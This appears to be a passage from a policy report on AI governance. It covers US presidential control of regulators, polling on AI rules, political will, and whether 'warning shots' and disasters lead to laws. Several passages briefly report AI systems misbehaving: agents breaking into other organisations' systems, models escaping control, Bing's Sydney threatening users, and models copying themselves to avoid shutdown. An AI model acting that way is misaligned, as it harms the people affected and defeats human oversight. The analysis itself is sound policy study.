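Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is a serious argument, because the agency is small and has no power to stop a model, so its findings matter only if someone with power hears them. The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June came from the Commerce Department, not from the testers. British experience also supports the argument, since the AI Security Institute is part of a government department and got the prime minister to repeat its warning. But the institute also publishes its work, so ministers who ignored a warning would have to do so in public. If CAISSI gained the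 president's attention but lost the right to publish, it would have influence only while the president wanted to listen.

The EU AI Office is not independent of elected leaders either. It is part of the European Commission, which decides whether to fine a developer and also negotiates with the United States over trade. Birhane and colleagues note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, explicitly advocated deregulation in October 2025.

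### The president's power to dismiss regulators

For 91 years, American law partly protected some regulators from political pressure. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, including against technology companies, and Congress gave many other commissions similar protection.

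In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of the three faults. The reason given in their dismissal letters was that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the earlier court had relied on an "almost fictional view" of the FTC as a body without executive power, as HR Dive reported.

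The ruling covers multi-member agencies that exercise executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. A president can therefore dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose independence the court upheld the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

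Supporters of presidential control argue that voters can punish a president for bad regulation but can't vote out a commissioner. The Civil Aeronautics Board gives this argument some support, since protection from dismissal did not keep that agency independent of the airlines. A president who wanted strict AI rules could now replace commissioners who resisted them. But a president who opposed such rules could remove anyone who tried to enforce them, so commissioners may never open a case. Dismissals can also remove the people who would object in public. The FTC normally has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and a minority member can publish a dissent when the majority drops an investigation. Justice Elena Kagan warned at an earlier stage of the case that the president could extinguish the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US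 Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

The ruling changes little for CAISSI, whose director had no such protection, as the dismissal in April showed. It also wouldn't affect the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model, which would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet. But Congress can no longer create a federal AI commission that can investigate and punish developers and whose members the president can't dismiss at will.

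Regulators can still be protected in other ways. The decision rests on the separation of powers in the federal government, so California can still shield its regulators from its governor. Congress could perhaps protect the members of a purely advisory body, though such a body could not order anything. Congress could also require CAISSI to publish its test results within a set number of days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A president could still dismiss the director, but suppressing a result would then be illegal, and Congress would know from a missing report that something was wrong.

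## Political will: opinion, parties and attention

What a US regulator does about AI depends largely on what elected leaders want, because those leaders can now dismiss or redirect most federal regulators. Critics often blame government inaction on a lack of political will, but sometimes they mean only that the government did not act. Post, Raile and Raile (2010) tried to make the term measurable in *Defining Political Will*. They define political will as the extent of committed support among decision-makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. They divide it into four elements: enough decision-makers, a shared understanding of the problem, commitment, and a remedy they think could work.

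"Enough" means enough to pass a policy and carry it out. Post and colleagues use the term veto players for the people or bodies whose consent a change requires. A US federal law on AI normally needs a majority in the House, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, so a bill to slow it could fail even with 66 senators behind it. In an autocracy, political will may be little more than the ruler's intention, but Post and colleagues note that most non-democratic governments also need several people or institutions to go along with a major change.

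Post and colleagues check for a shared understanding by looking at whether decision-makers describe the problem in similar terms and have put it on the formal agenda. Suppose 240 of the 435 House members want to regulate AI, but 60 are thinking of children's chatbots, 60 of electricity prices, 60 of lost jobs and 60 of models escaping control. A majority would then favor regulation without agreeing on which problem it should address.

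Commitment is the hardest element to observe. Signs of it include staff time spent on analysis, public statements that would be embarrassing to abandon, and pressure from constituents. The remedy needs money, sanctions and people to enforce it. Post and colleagues therefore count capacity as part of political will. A government that passes an AI law but gives the regulator no staff would lack political will by their definition.

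*Understanding change as politics not political will*, published on the British government's website, objects to the concept of political will. It treats inaction as a collective-action problem, where people who would all gain from a change may each leave the burden of achieving it to others. The two approaches are compatible, since Post and colleagues offer a way to find the missing element but don't explain why it is missing.

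### Majorities that get no law

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls soon afterwards showed that about 90 percent of Americans favoured background checks on all gun buyers. The following April, a bipartisan proposal to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales won 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. When Gallup then asked whether the Senate should have passed it, only 65 percent of Americans said yes.

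*Defining Public Will* (Raile, Raile and colleagues, 2014) used gun control as its case study and argued that public will requires more than majority opinion, because people must also agree on a remedy and keep up collective action. Political will belongs to decision-makers, so it is distinct from both broad support for a rule and the rule's salience, which is the weight voters give it.

A legislator might vote against a popular rule because its opponents are more likely than its supporters to choose a candidate over it. Suppose 80 percent of voters favour the rule, but only 2 percent of them would choose a candidate because of it, while 15 percent of the 20 percent who oppose it would do so. Supporting the rule would then win the legislator the votes of 1.6 percent of the electorate and lose those of 3 percent.

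### What Americans want

Support for AI rules in the United States is about as high as it was for background checks. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), found that 91 percent of adults thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74 percent who called it very important. Eighty-six percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

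A day earlier, the same pollster had published a survey of registered voters, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), in which 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This is closer to a measure of political pressure, but voters with that preference can still choose a candidate on other grounds.

The word "guardrails" also lets people imagine whichever rule they like. Support is lower when the wording is blunter. Nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from the same month. Most people also know little about the technology. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Their average score was 48 percent, about what guessing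 would produce. Voters who want a rule but can't easily judge one may be satisfied with a weak law, or with the voluntary safety agreement that Trump and technology executives announced the day before Quinnipiac published its AI poll.

Fear of catastrophe is common too. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. A politician could respond to the larger group with rules on fraud or deepfakes that do nothing about loss of control.

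### AI against other issues

Opinion looks different when people have to weigh AI regulation against competition with China. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Forty-three percent chose limited regulation, 33 percent chose strict rules, and 23 percent were unsure. The comparison with Quinnipiac's poll is inexact because AI agents broke into other organisations' systems between the two polls. But 69 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents also said it was important to stay ahead of China in AI.

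AI ranks lower still when voters weigh it against other issues. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in late October, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). In a spring survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff had named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Of those staff, 93 percent listed inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent listed AI or data centres. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

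| What people had to decide | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether guardrails are important | 91% said yes | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Whether to require safety standards even if they slow AI | 86% said yes | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Whether limited regulation is riskier than rules that might help China | 43% said yes | Napolitan News Service, March |
| Which three issues would matter most to voters (asked of congressional staff) | 6% included AI or data centres | Punchbowl News, spring |
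| What drove their vote | 1% said AI | Buchanan, cited by Mills, November |

Exit polls suggest that AI mattered more to voters than Buchanan's figure implies. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Both results can be right, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. Opponents of development also won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests about data centres. Unlike a vote for a candidate, a ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without giving up anything on the economy.

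An issue can affect politicians without deciding many votes. Mills reports that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping to shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

But this pressure was more about data centers than AI models. Voters objected to electricity bills, water use and the lack of jobs in the finished buildings. A governor can respond by refusing a building permit, which does not change how models are tested. Buchanan's respondents did include AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, so some of the anger could turn into support for safety rules if legislators connected the two issues.

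### Opinion in Europe and China

European surveys also show support for oversight, though these figures predate the events of 2026. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed about 3,500 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 88 percent thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Britain still has no such general power over frontier models. In a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey by the European Commission, 84 percent of more than 26,000 people across the EU agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency. That question covers a much narrower issue than catastrophic risk, so the result is weak evidence about whether voters would back withdrawing a popular model.

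In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But the Chinese sample was online and more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested for this kind of caution in a 2024 study of support for the Communist Party. More than 90 percent of people expressed support when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did when the survey method hid individual answers. Chinese polls are therefore a poor guide to how much risk the public would accept, and the will of senior officials matters more in China than public opinion.

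### Parties, factions and leaders

American voters are less divided over AI than over many other issues. Rutgers found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, though its sample was not random. The gap is wider on the pace of development. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Republicans also put more weight on competing with China. When Fox News (2026) asked in May whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries, six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. An international agreement on AI would therefore probably divide the parties more than a domestic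 testing law would.

Neither party has won most voters' trust on AI yet. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 42 percent of voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 29 percent trusted Republicans more. The remaining 29 percent saw no difference or gave no opinion, the largest such group for any of seven issues. But if Democrats campaign on this advantage, Republican voters may start to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

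Experiments on other policies suggest that this could happen. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal position on an issue, others that he supported the conservative one, and a third group nothing about his view. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they thought was his, especially those who knew little about politics. But in a 2011 study, John Bullock found that when people received detailed information about a policy, its content influenced them at least as much as the parties' positions did. Neither study covered AI, but the low scores in the Rutgers quiz suggest that many voters would have little knowledge to weigh against a leader's endorsement.

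*Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 73 percent of Republicans prioritized safety and 18 percent prioritized innovation. Although 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump overall, only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent were unsure. Only 42 percent believed that he put innovation first, while 28 percent thought he put safety first and the rest didn't know. Many therefore hadn't noticed a disagreement with him, so the poll doesn't show whether they would still support safety if they had. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of a group of Republicans that Trump opposes mandatory testing and then comparing the two halves' support for it.

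Members of Congress disagree about AI regulation within their parties as well as between them. The FRONTIER Act, the Lieu–Moran bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the SAFE AI Act outline all have sponsors from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, even though the White House wanted to limit state rules. Democrats have also split in California, where the Democratic legislature passed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

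This is good evidence that AI has not become a purely partisan issue, but weaker evidence of political will. Introducing a bill is easy for a legislator, and Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills introduced. The sponsors also disagree about the remedy, including whether federal law should displace state rules. By Post and colleagues' standard, Congress is beginning to form a shared understanding but lacks an agreed solution and a large enough group committed to it.

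### Whether will is the bottleneck

*The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that good safety practices already exist and that companies don't apply them because nobody forces them to. Its author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The author counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI safety work, and concludes that extra effort would do more good in advocacy than in research. The author discloses running a think tank that does such advocacy.

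The essay describes the levels a policymaker passes through on the way to action. The lowest is having had a conversation about the danger. Higher levels include discussing it publicly and proposing legislation on it, which about three members of Congress had done. By mid-2026 some 40 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, a number that had doubled roughly every five and a half months. If that pace continued, a majority of the 535 members would have done so within about 15 months. But few trends of this kind last, and a member who mentions a danger in a hearing may be far from voting for a costly remedy.

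Some of the evidence that policymakers are unaware of the risk of losing control of AI is weak. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover", and fewer than 1 percent explicitly mentioned existential risk. These counts include only exact phrases, and about 7 percent of the submissions raised loss of control in some form. Policymakers may also have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has reported that people in global policy circles often see talk of very powerful AI as impolite and as an American idea. More conversations would do little to persuade someone who distrusts the people making the argument, unless those people had no ties to American companies.

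Ball also fears that governments will lock in bad rules if they act before they understand the problem. The force of this objection depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can reasonably wait for better evidence, while someone who puts it near 50 percent will see a clumsy law as the smaller danger. Others worry that experts who advocate openly would lose their invitations to technical discussions. Still others expect political will to rise by itself as AI becomes more powerful, but according to the essay, it may rise too late, and governments would then need officials who already understood the problem.

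Research may still matter more than the essay's title implies. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if governments and companies make roughly their present effort, and about 19 percent under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, political will would more than halve the risk and still leave it at almost one in five. Part of the reduction would also come from giving researchers time to find better methods. Officials convinced of the danger will need a remedy that works, and nobody yet has a complete one for controlling very capable models.

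### How attention rises and falls

Advocates may have only a short time in which to turn public concern into law. The American economist Anthony Downs explained why in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which describes an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
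3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened by the cost or get bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem receives little attention, with occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created earlier often continue.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if it arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. Catastrophic risk from AI fits the first two conditions well, since hardly anyone has suffered from it so far and more than a billion people use products made by the companies developing AI. It fits the third less well because new models and incidents keep AI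 in the news. Data centres may hold public attention longer than catastrophic risk because people living nearby get an electricity bill every month.

The autumn 2026 polls look like the second stage of Downs's cycle. Americans say they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety, but they haven't yet had to give up a product or a job for it. The cycle predicts that some of the 86 percent who support safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" will change their minds when they have to make such sacrifices. Downs gave no length for any stage, so the cycle doesn't predict when this will happen. His fifth stage also suggests that, while concern is high, legislators should set up a testing agency with permanent staff and its own budget rather than rely on voluntary promises by companies, which depend on someone still watching. Such an agency can continue its work after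 the public has moved on.

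## Whether a warning produces action

Advocates of AI regulation who expect public concern to fade often hope that a shock will revive it. Officials tend to find catastrophic risk abstract, and a smaller disaster or a frightening near miss might make it real to them. There are precedents. Governments created the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, as *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) points out. For AI, the hope rests on five premises:

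1. A warning shot will occur.
2. It will come early enough to act on.
3. People will read it as a sign of the larger danger.
4. It will create political will.
5. The response will fit the danger.

### Whether a warning comes, and when

Early writing on AI safety often rejected the premise that there would be a visible warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, expected that a small team might build a system able to improve itself, which could go from obscurity to overwhelming power within weeks or hours. The public would then see almost nothing before the catastrophe. In a 2017 essay, he added that no event would serve as a "fire alarm" that let everyone know it had become socially acceptable to act.

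*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this assumption looks weaker now, partly because AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. A system might therefore misbehave in public before it can cause a catastrophe. A July 2026 press article, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), applied the term to the attack on Hugging Face.

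A model capable enough to be a serious threat might behave well until nobody could stop it. Developers may also keep the most informative incidents to themselves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), notes that companies face more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one contained within their own systems.

The second premise is harder to defend, because the evidence that would convince a doubter may arrive only when the danger is almost out of control. One AI researcher, asked what would be convincing, named an AI seizing a data centre. A severe disaster could also take up the time governments need to act on the warning. If somebody used AI to engineer a pandemic, governments would spend a year or more managing the disease while developers went on training models.

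### Reading the warning

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern Branwen objects to the concept of a warning shot, which he calls "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He argues that people who say they will worry about AI once they see a warning shot are only saying that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so anyone who doubts the danger can cite it as proof that things are fine, as people have done with the Cold War's nuclear near misses.

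Branwen's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some users in early 2023. It had no means of carrying out the threats, so people found them funny and turned them into jokes and songs, while Microsoft patched the behaviour. Branwen expects early attempts at deception by AI to look just as clumsy and harmless. Engineers call a similar pattern the normalisation of deviance. Staff at a plant see that a fault has caused no harm and come to regard it as normal, until it combines with other faults and causes an accident.

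Defining a warning as any event that reveals a larger danger in time to act avoids the circularity. Whether a warning has occurred then depends on the danger, not on whether anyone was persuaded, so a real warning can go unheeded. But Branwen's practical point still holds, because people who don't decide beforehand what would change their minds can dismiss each event as it comes.

Deciding beforehand helps less than one might hope. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk and looked for findings that would bring their views closer. The most important would be evaluators discovering that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even that would have raised the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, which implies that they considered the finding about ten times likelier in a dangerous world than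 in a safe one. Someone who started at 10 percent and gave the evidence the same weight would end at about 53 percent. The same event can therefore alarm one official and leave another almost unmoved, which is a good reason to explain the danger to officials before anything happens.

People may also blame the wrong cause. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and even proof that a pathogen came from a laboratory would not show whether AI had helped to design it. The best evidence might be a user's conversations with a model, which the developer may not have kept. News coverage can also affect where people place blame. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found in the 1980s that television viewers tended to blame the individual for poverty when they saw a story about one poor person, and society when they saw poverty presented as a general trend. Coverage of an AI incident could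 similarly lead people to blame one careless company and overlook a problem common to all capable models.

A run of small incidents may never feel like a warning. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed people the same warming trend either as a temperature curve or as a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter. People who saw the lake record perceived a larger effect of climate change. Testing agencies could likewise report each year whether any model had crossed a fixed line, such as copying itself without help, instead of publishing another slightly higher score.

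### How events turn into laws

Recognising a danger still doesn't produce a law. The American political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three streams that flow through government largely independently of one another:

- In the **problem stream**, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, because of a statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme.
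- In the **policy stream**, specialists draft, combine and discard proposals. Those that survive seem workable, affordable and acceptable.
- In the **politics stream**, elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups change what leaders are willing to do.

A new problem or a change in politics can open a policy window, but somebody has to connect the streams before it closes. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, and they often wait years for a problem they can attach their solution to. A warning shot mostly affects the problem stream. It can make a danger look urgent, but it doesn't provide a workable bill and may not change who holds power.

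ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and politicians who had ignored AI suddenly wanted to discuss it. The European Union already had a draft AI Act, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models. Britain and the United States founded testing institutes. There was no draft treaty to build on, and the British summit of November 2023 ended in a non-binding declaration.

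Thomas Birkland tested the effect of disasters more systematically. He studied "potential focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. They are "potential" because the definition doesn't depend on whether anything followed, which avoids the circularity that Branwen objects to.

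*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Attention to the problems an event revealed was greater when the event did more damage and received more news coverage, but what happened next depended heavily on the politics of each field. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years. With photographs of oil-soaked birds in the news, it passed the Oil Pollution Act without a dissenting vote, and the president signed it in August 1990.

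The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results in Congress. Nobody could photograph its effects, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already taken sides. An organised group of seismologists and engineers pressed for better policy after each earthquake, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes.

These findings suggest that an AI accident would have most influence if it caused visible harm and if experts with a ready proposal could agree on what it meant. They also make the timing problem look worse, because even after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when conditions strongly favoured action, a law took 17 months to pass.

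Companies can react faster than legislatures, but only if someone controls the technology. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). New image generators brought no comparable restraint on deepfakes, which anonymous users make. The comparison covers only three fatal crashes, but control is a plausible explanation for the difference. Developers have this control over frontier models that run on their own computers, but not over those that anyone can download.

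### Five disasters and the agreements that followed

A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 released very little radiation and killed nobody immediately, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. A presidential commission prompted changes to operator training and emergency planning, the industry set up its own inspection body, and US regulators approved no new reactors until 2012. Foreign governments studied the accident, but they saw it as an American failure that Americans could fix, and no treaty followed.

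The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a state to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across its borders, and the other organises emergency help. The IAEA already had experts and lawyers, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

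Governments were also able to adopt the Chernobyl conventions quickly because the aims were modest. The conventions did not set a safety standard for reactors. Governments adopted a treaty on reactor safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. If AI regulation follows the same pattern, a duty to report accidents is likely to come before a limit on dangerous models.

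The ozone treaty went further but took much longer to prepare. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Industry fought regulation for about a decade. When British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985, governments brought together by the United Nations Environment Programme had already signed a framework convention, but it required no cuts. DuPont, the largest producer, then came to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, backed a strong treaty even though the administration generally disliked regulation. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the world has since phased out about 98 percent of the substances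 it covers.

A severe accident does not always lead to binding rules. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 received the same top rating on the international scale for nuclear events as Chernobyl, but IAEA members responded with a non-binding action plan. Part of the reason may be that treaties on notification, assistance and safety already existed, so Fukushima did not expose a gap in international law as obvious as the one Chernobyl had exposed.

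COVID-19 did far more damage than any of the others. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites estimates of between 19.2 million and 36.3 million excess deaths. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. The treaty has no means of enforcement, the United States did not join, and the negotiators postponed the rules on sharing pathogens.

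Five conditions appear to separate Chernobyl and the ozone hole from the cases that produced little action. The table shows how they apply to Chernobyl, COVID-19 and a possible AI disaster.

| Condition | Chernobyl | COVID-19 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institution with expertise and standing | IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member | WHO, with no power to enforce | No comparable body |
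| Clear attribution | Fallout traceable to one reactor | Disputed origin | Often dependent on the developer's records |
| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | Deaths in nearly every country | Possible, since many countries use the same models |
| Political alignment | Pressure from neighbours and a Soviet turn towards openness | US–Chinese blame and competition for vaccines | US–Chinese rivalry |
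| An available solution | Existing guidelines | Vaccines within a year, but no agreed way to share them | Draft national laws, but no complete method of controlling very capable models |

This is a useful checklist, but five famous cases can't show that each condition is necessary. Five conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways, and five cases cover at most five of those. The conditions also come from the same cases they explain. The ozone treaty fits one condition poorly, because conclusive evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole arrived only after governments had signed. A list of disasters also leaves out agreements that no disaster prompted, such as the treaties on Antarctica and outer space.

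Chatham House compared the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, and drew up a similar list. The financial crisis led to stricter bank rules because central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and authority to act. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and changed how Britain handles cyber emergencies, but it produced little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. Chatham House thinks crises that hit all the major powers equally offer the best prospects for action. Chernobyl is an exception, since it barely affected the United States. Perhaps a duty to notify is light enough that countries will accept it even if they haven't suffered equally. The clearest finding common to both comparisons is that it helps to have institutions in place before a crisis.

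### What COVID-19 implies for AI

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, drew a bleaker conclusion in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to practise by pushing for restrictions on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Few people profit from this work, much of it depends on public money, and a pandemic had just killed millions. He argued that if governments could not restrict it under those conditions, they would not restrict AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it. More than a year later he judged that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing".

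The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has established that research caused the pandemic. COVID-19 was a clear warning about pandemics, but people dispute whether it was also a warning about laboratories. A smaller and clearer warning had worked better. After federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples in 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, though it lifted the pause in 2017. President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began.

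Readers of Soares's post offered other counterexamples, including the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the verified destruction of most chemical weapons. One cited the philosopher Anders Sandberg's rule of thumb that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had limited military value, and CFCs had substitutes. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for AI because many states wanted them, but both superpowers benefited from preventing other states from getting them. Advanced AI is valuable to the companies and states that would have to restrain themselves, so Soares's conclusion remains plausible even though his main example does not prove it.

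### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

Other people in the field think this pessimism underestimates governments. In 2016, Stefan Schubert, who researches long-term risks, described a "sleepwalk bias", the habit of imagining that people will not change course to avoid a foreseeable disaster. Late in 2023, critics of AI safety pessimism used similar reasoning against stories in which an AI system kills a thousand people and news outlets move on within days. They said such stories assume an inattentive humanity.

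By then President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had held its summit, and leading scientists had warned publicly of extinction, although AI had done little harm so far. The critics expected AI's abilities to grow visibly over years, giving officials time to study failures and tighten the rules. They therefore thought advocates should worry more about the quality of regulation than about whether it would happen. One forecast gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

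The prediction about attention has held up well. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, two months before the elections, lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals in response to models that had escaped control. The EU, California and New York have also adopted binding rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025 and that these policies informed the three laws.

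The prediction that rules would tighten as models improved has been less accurate in Washington, where federal rules became looser while models improved greatly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. *When the models move faster than the rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes how the administration's July 2025 action plan promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation" and kept its security measures voluntary. Federal policy has since moved partly back toward tighter rules, but none of the bills before Congress has become law.

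*AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes another bill, by Nathaniel Moran, that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Such a bill would be easier to pass than one granting the power to stop models, and it resembles the first convention after Chernobyl.

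The forecast about deception tests still has more than eight years to run. So far the critics have been right that governments would notice AI, but wrong to treat that attention as a reliable sign of steady regulation. Biden's order looked like the start of a trend, but it depended on one president. The critics' optimism also relied on gradual progress, which makes it easy for people to get used to each new incident.

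### Strong responses to the wrong problem

A warning can produce strong political will and still leave the danger in place. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government reorganised its emergency agencies around terrorism. According to *Thomas A. Birkland*, a Scholars Strategy Network profile that summarises his later work, this eroded the government's ability to manage natural disasters, as Hurricane Katrina revealed four years later. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants by 2022. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that fossil fuels, mainly coal, had replaced much of the lost power and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

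After a cyberattack carried out with AI, governments might spend heavily on AI systems that find and repair security flaws. This would be a sensible defence against the next attack, but it would do little about a model that evades its developer's control, and it would give governments another reason to want more capable models quickly. Legislators are also more likely to draft rules badly when they poorly understand the technology. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to bypass digital locks even in some cases where the copying was lawful, and security researchers complained that it discouraged their work.

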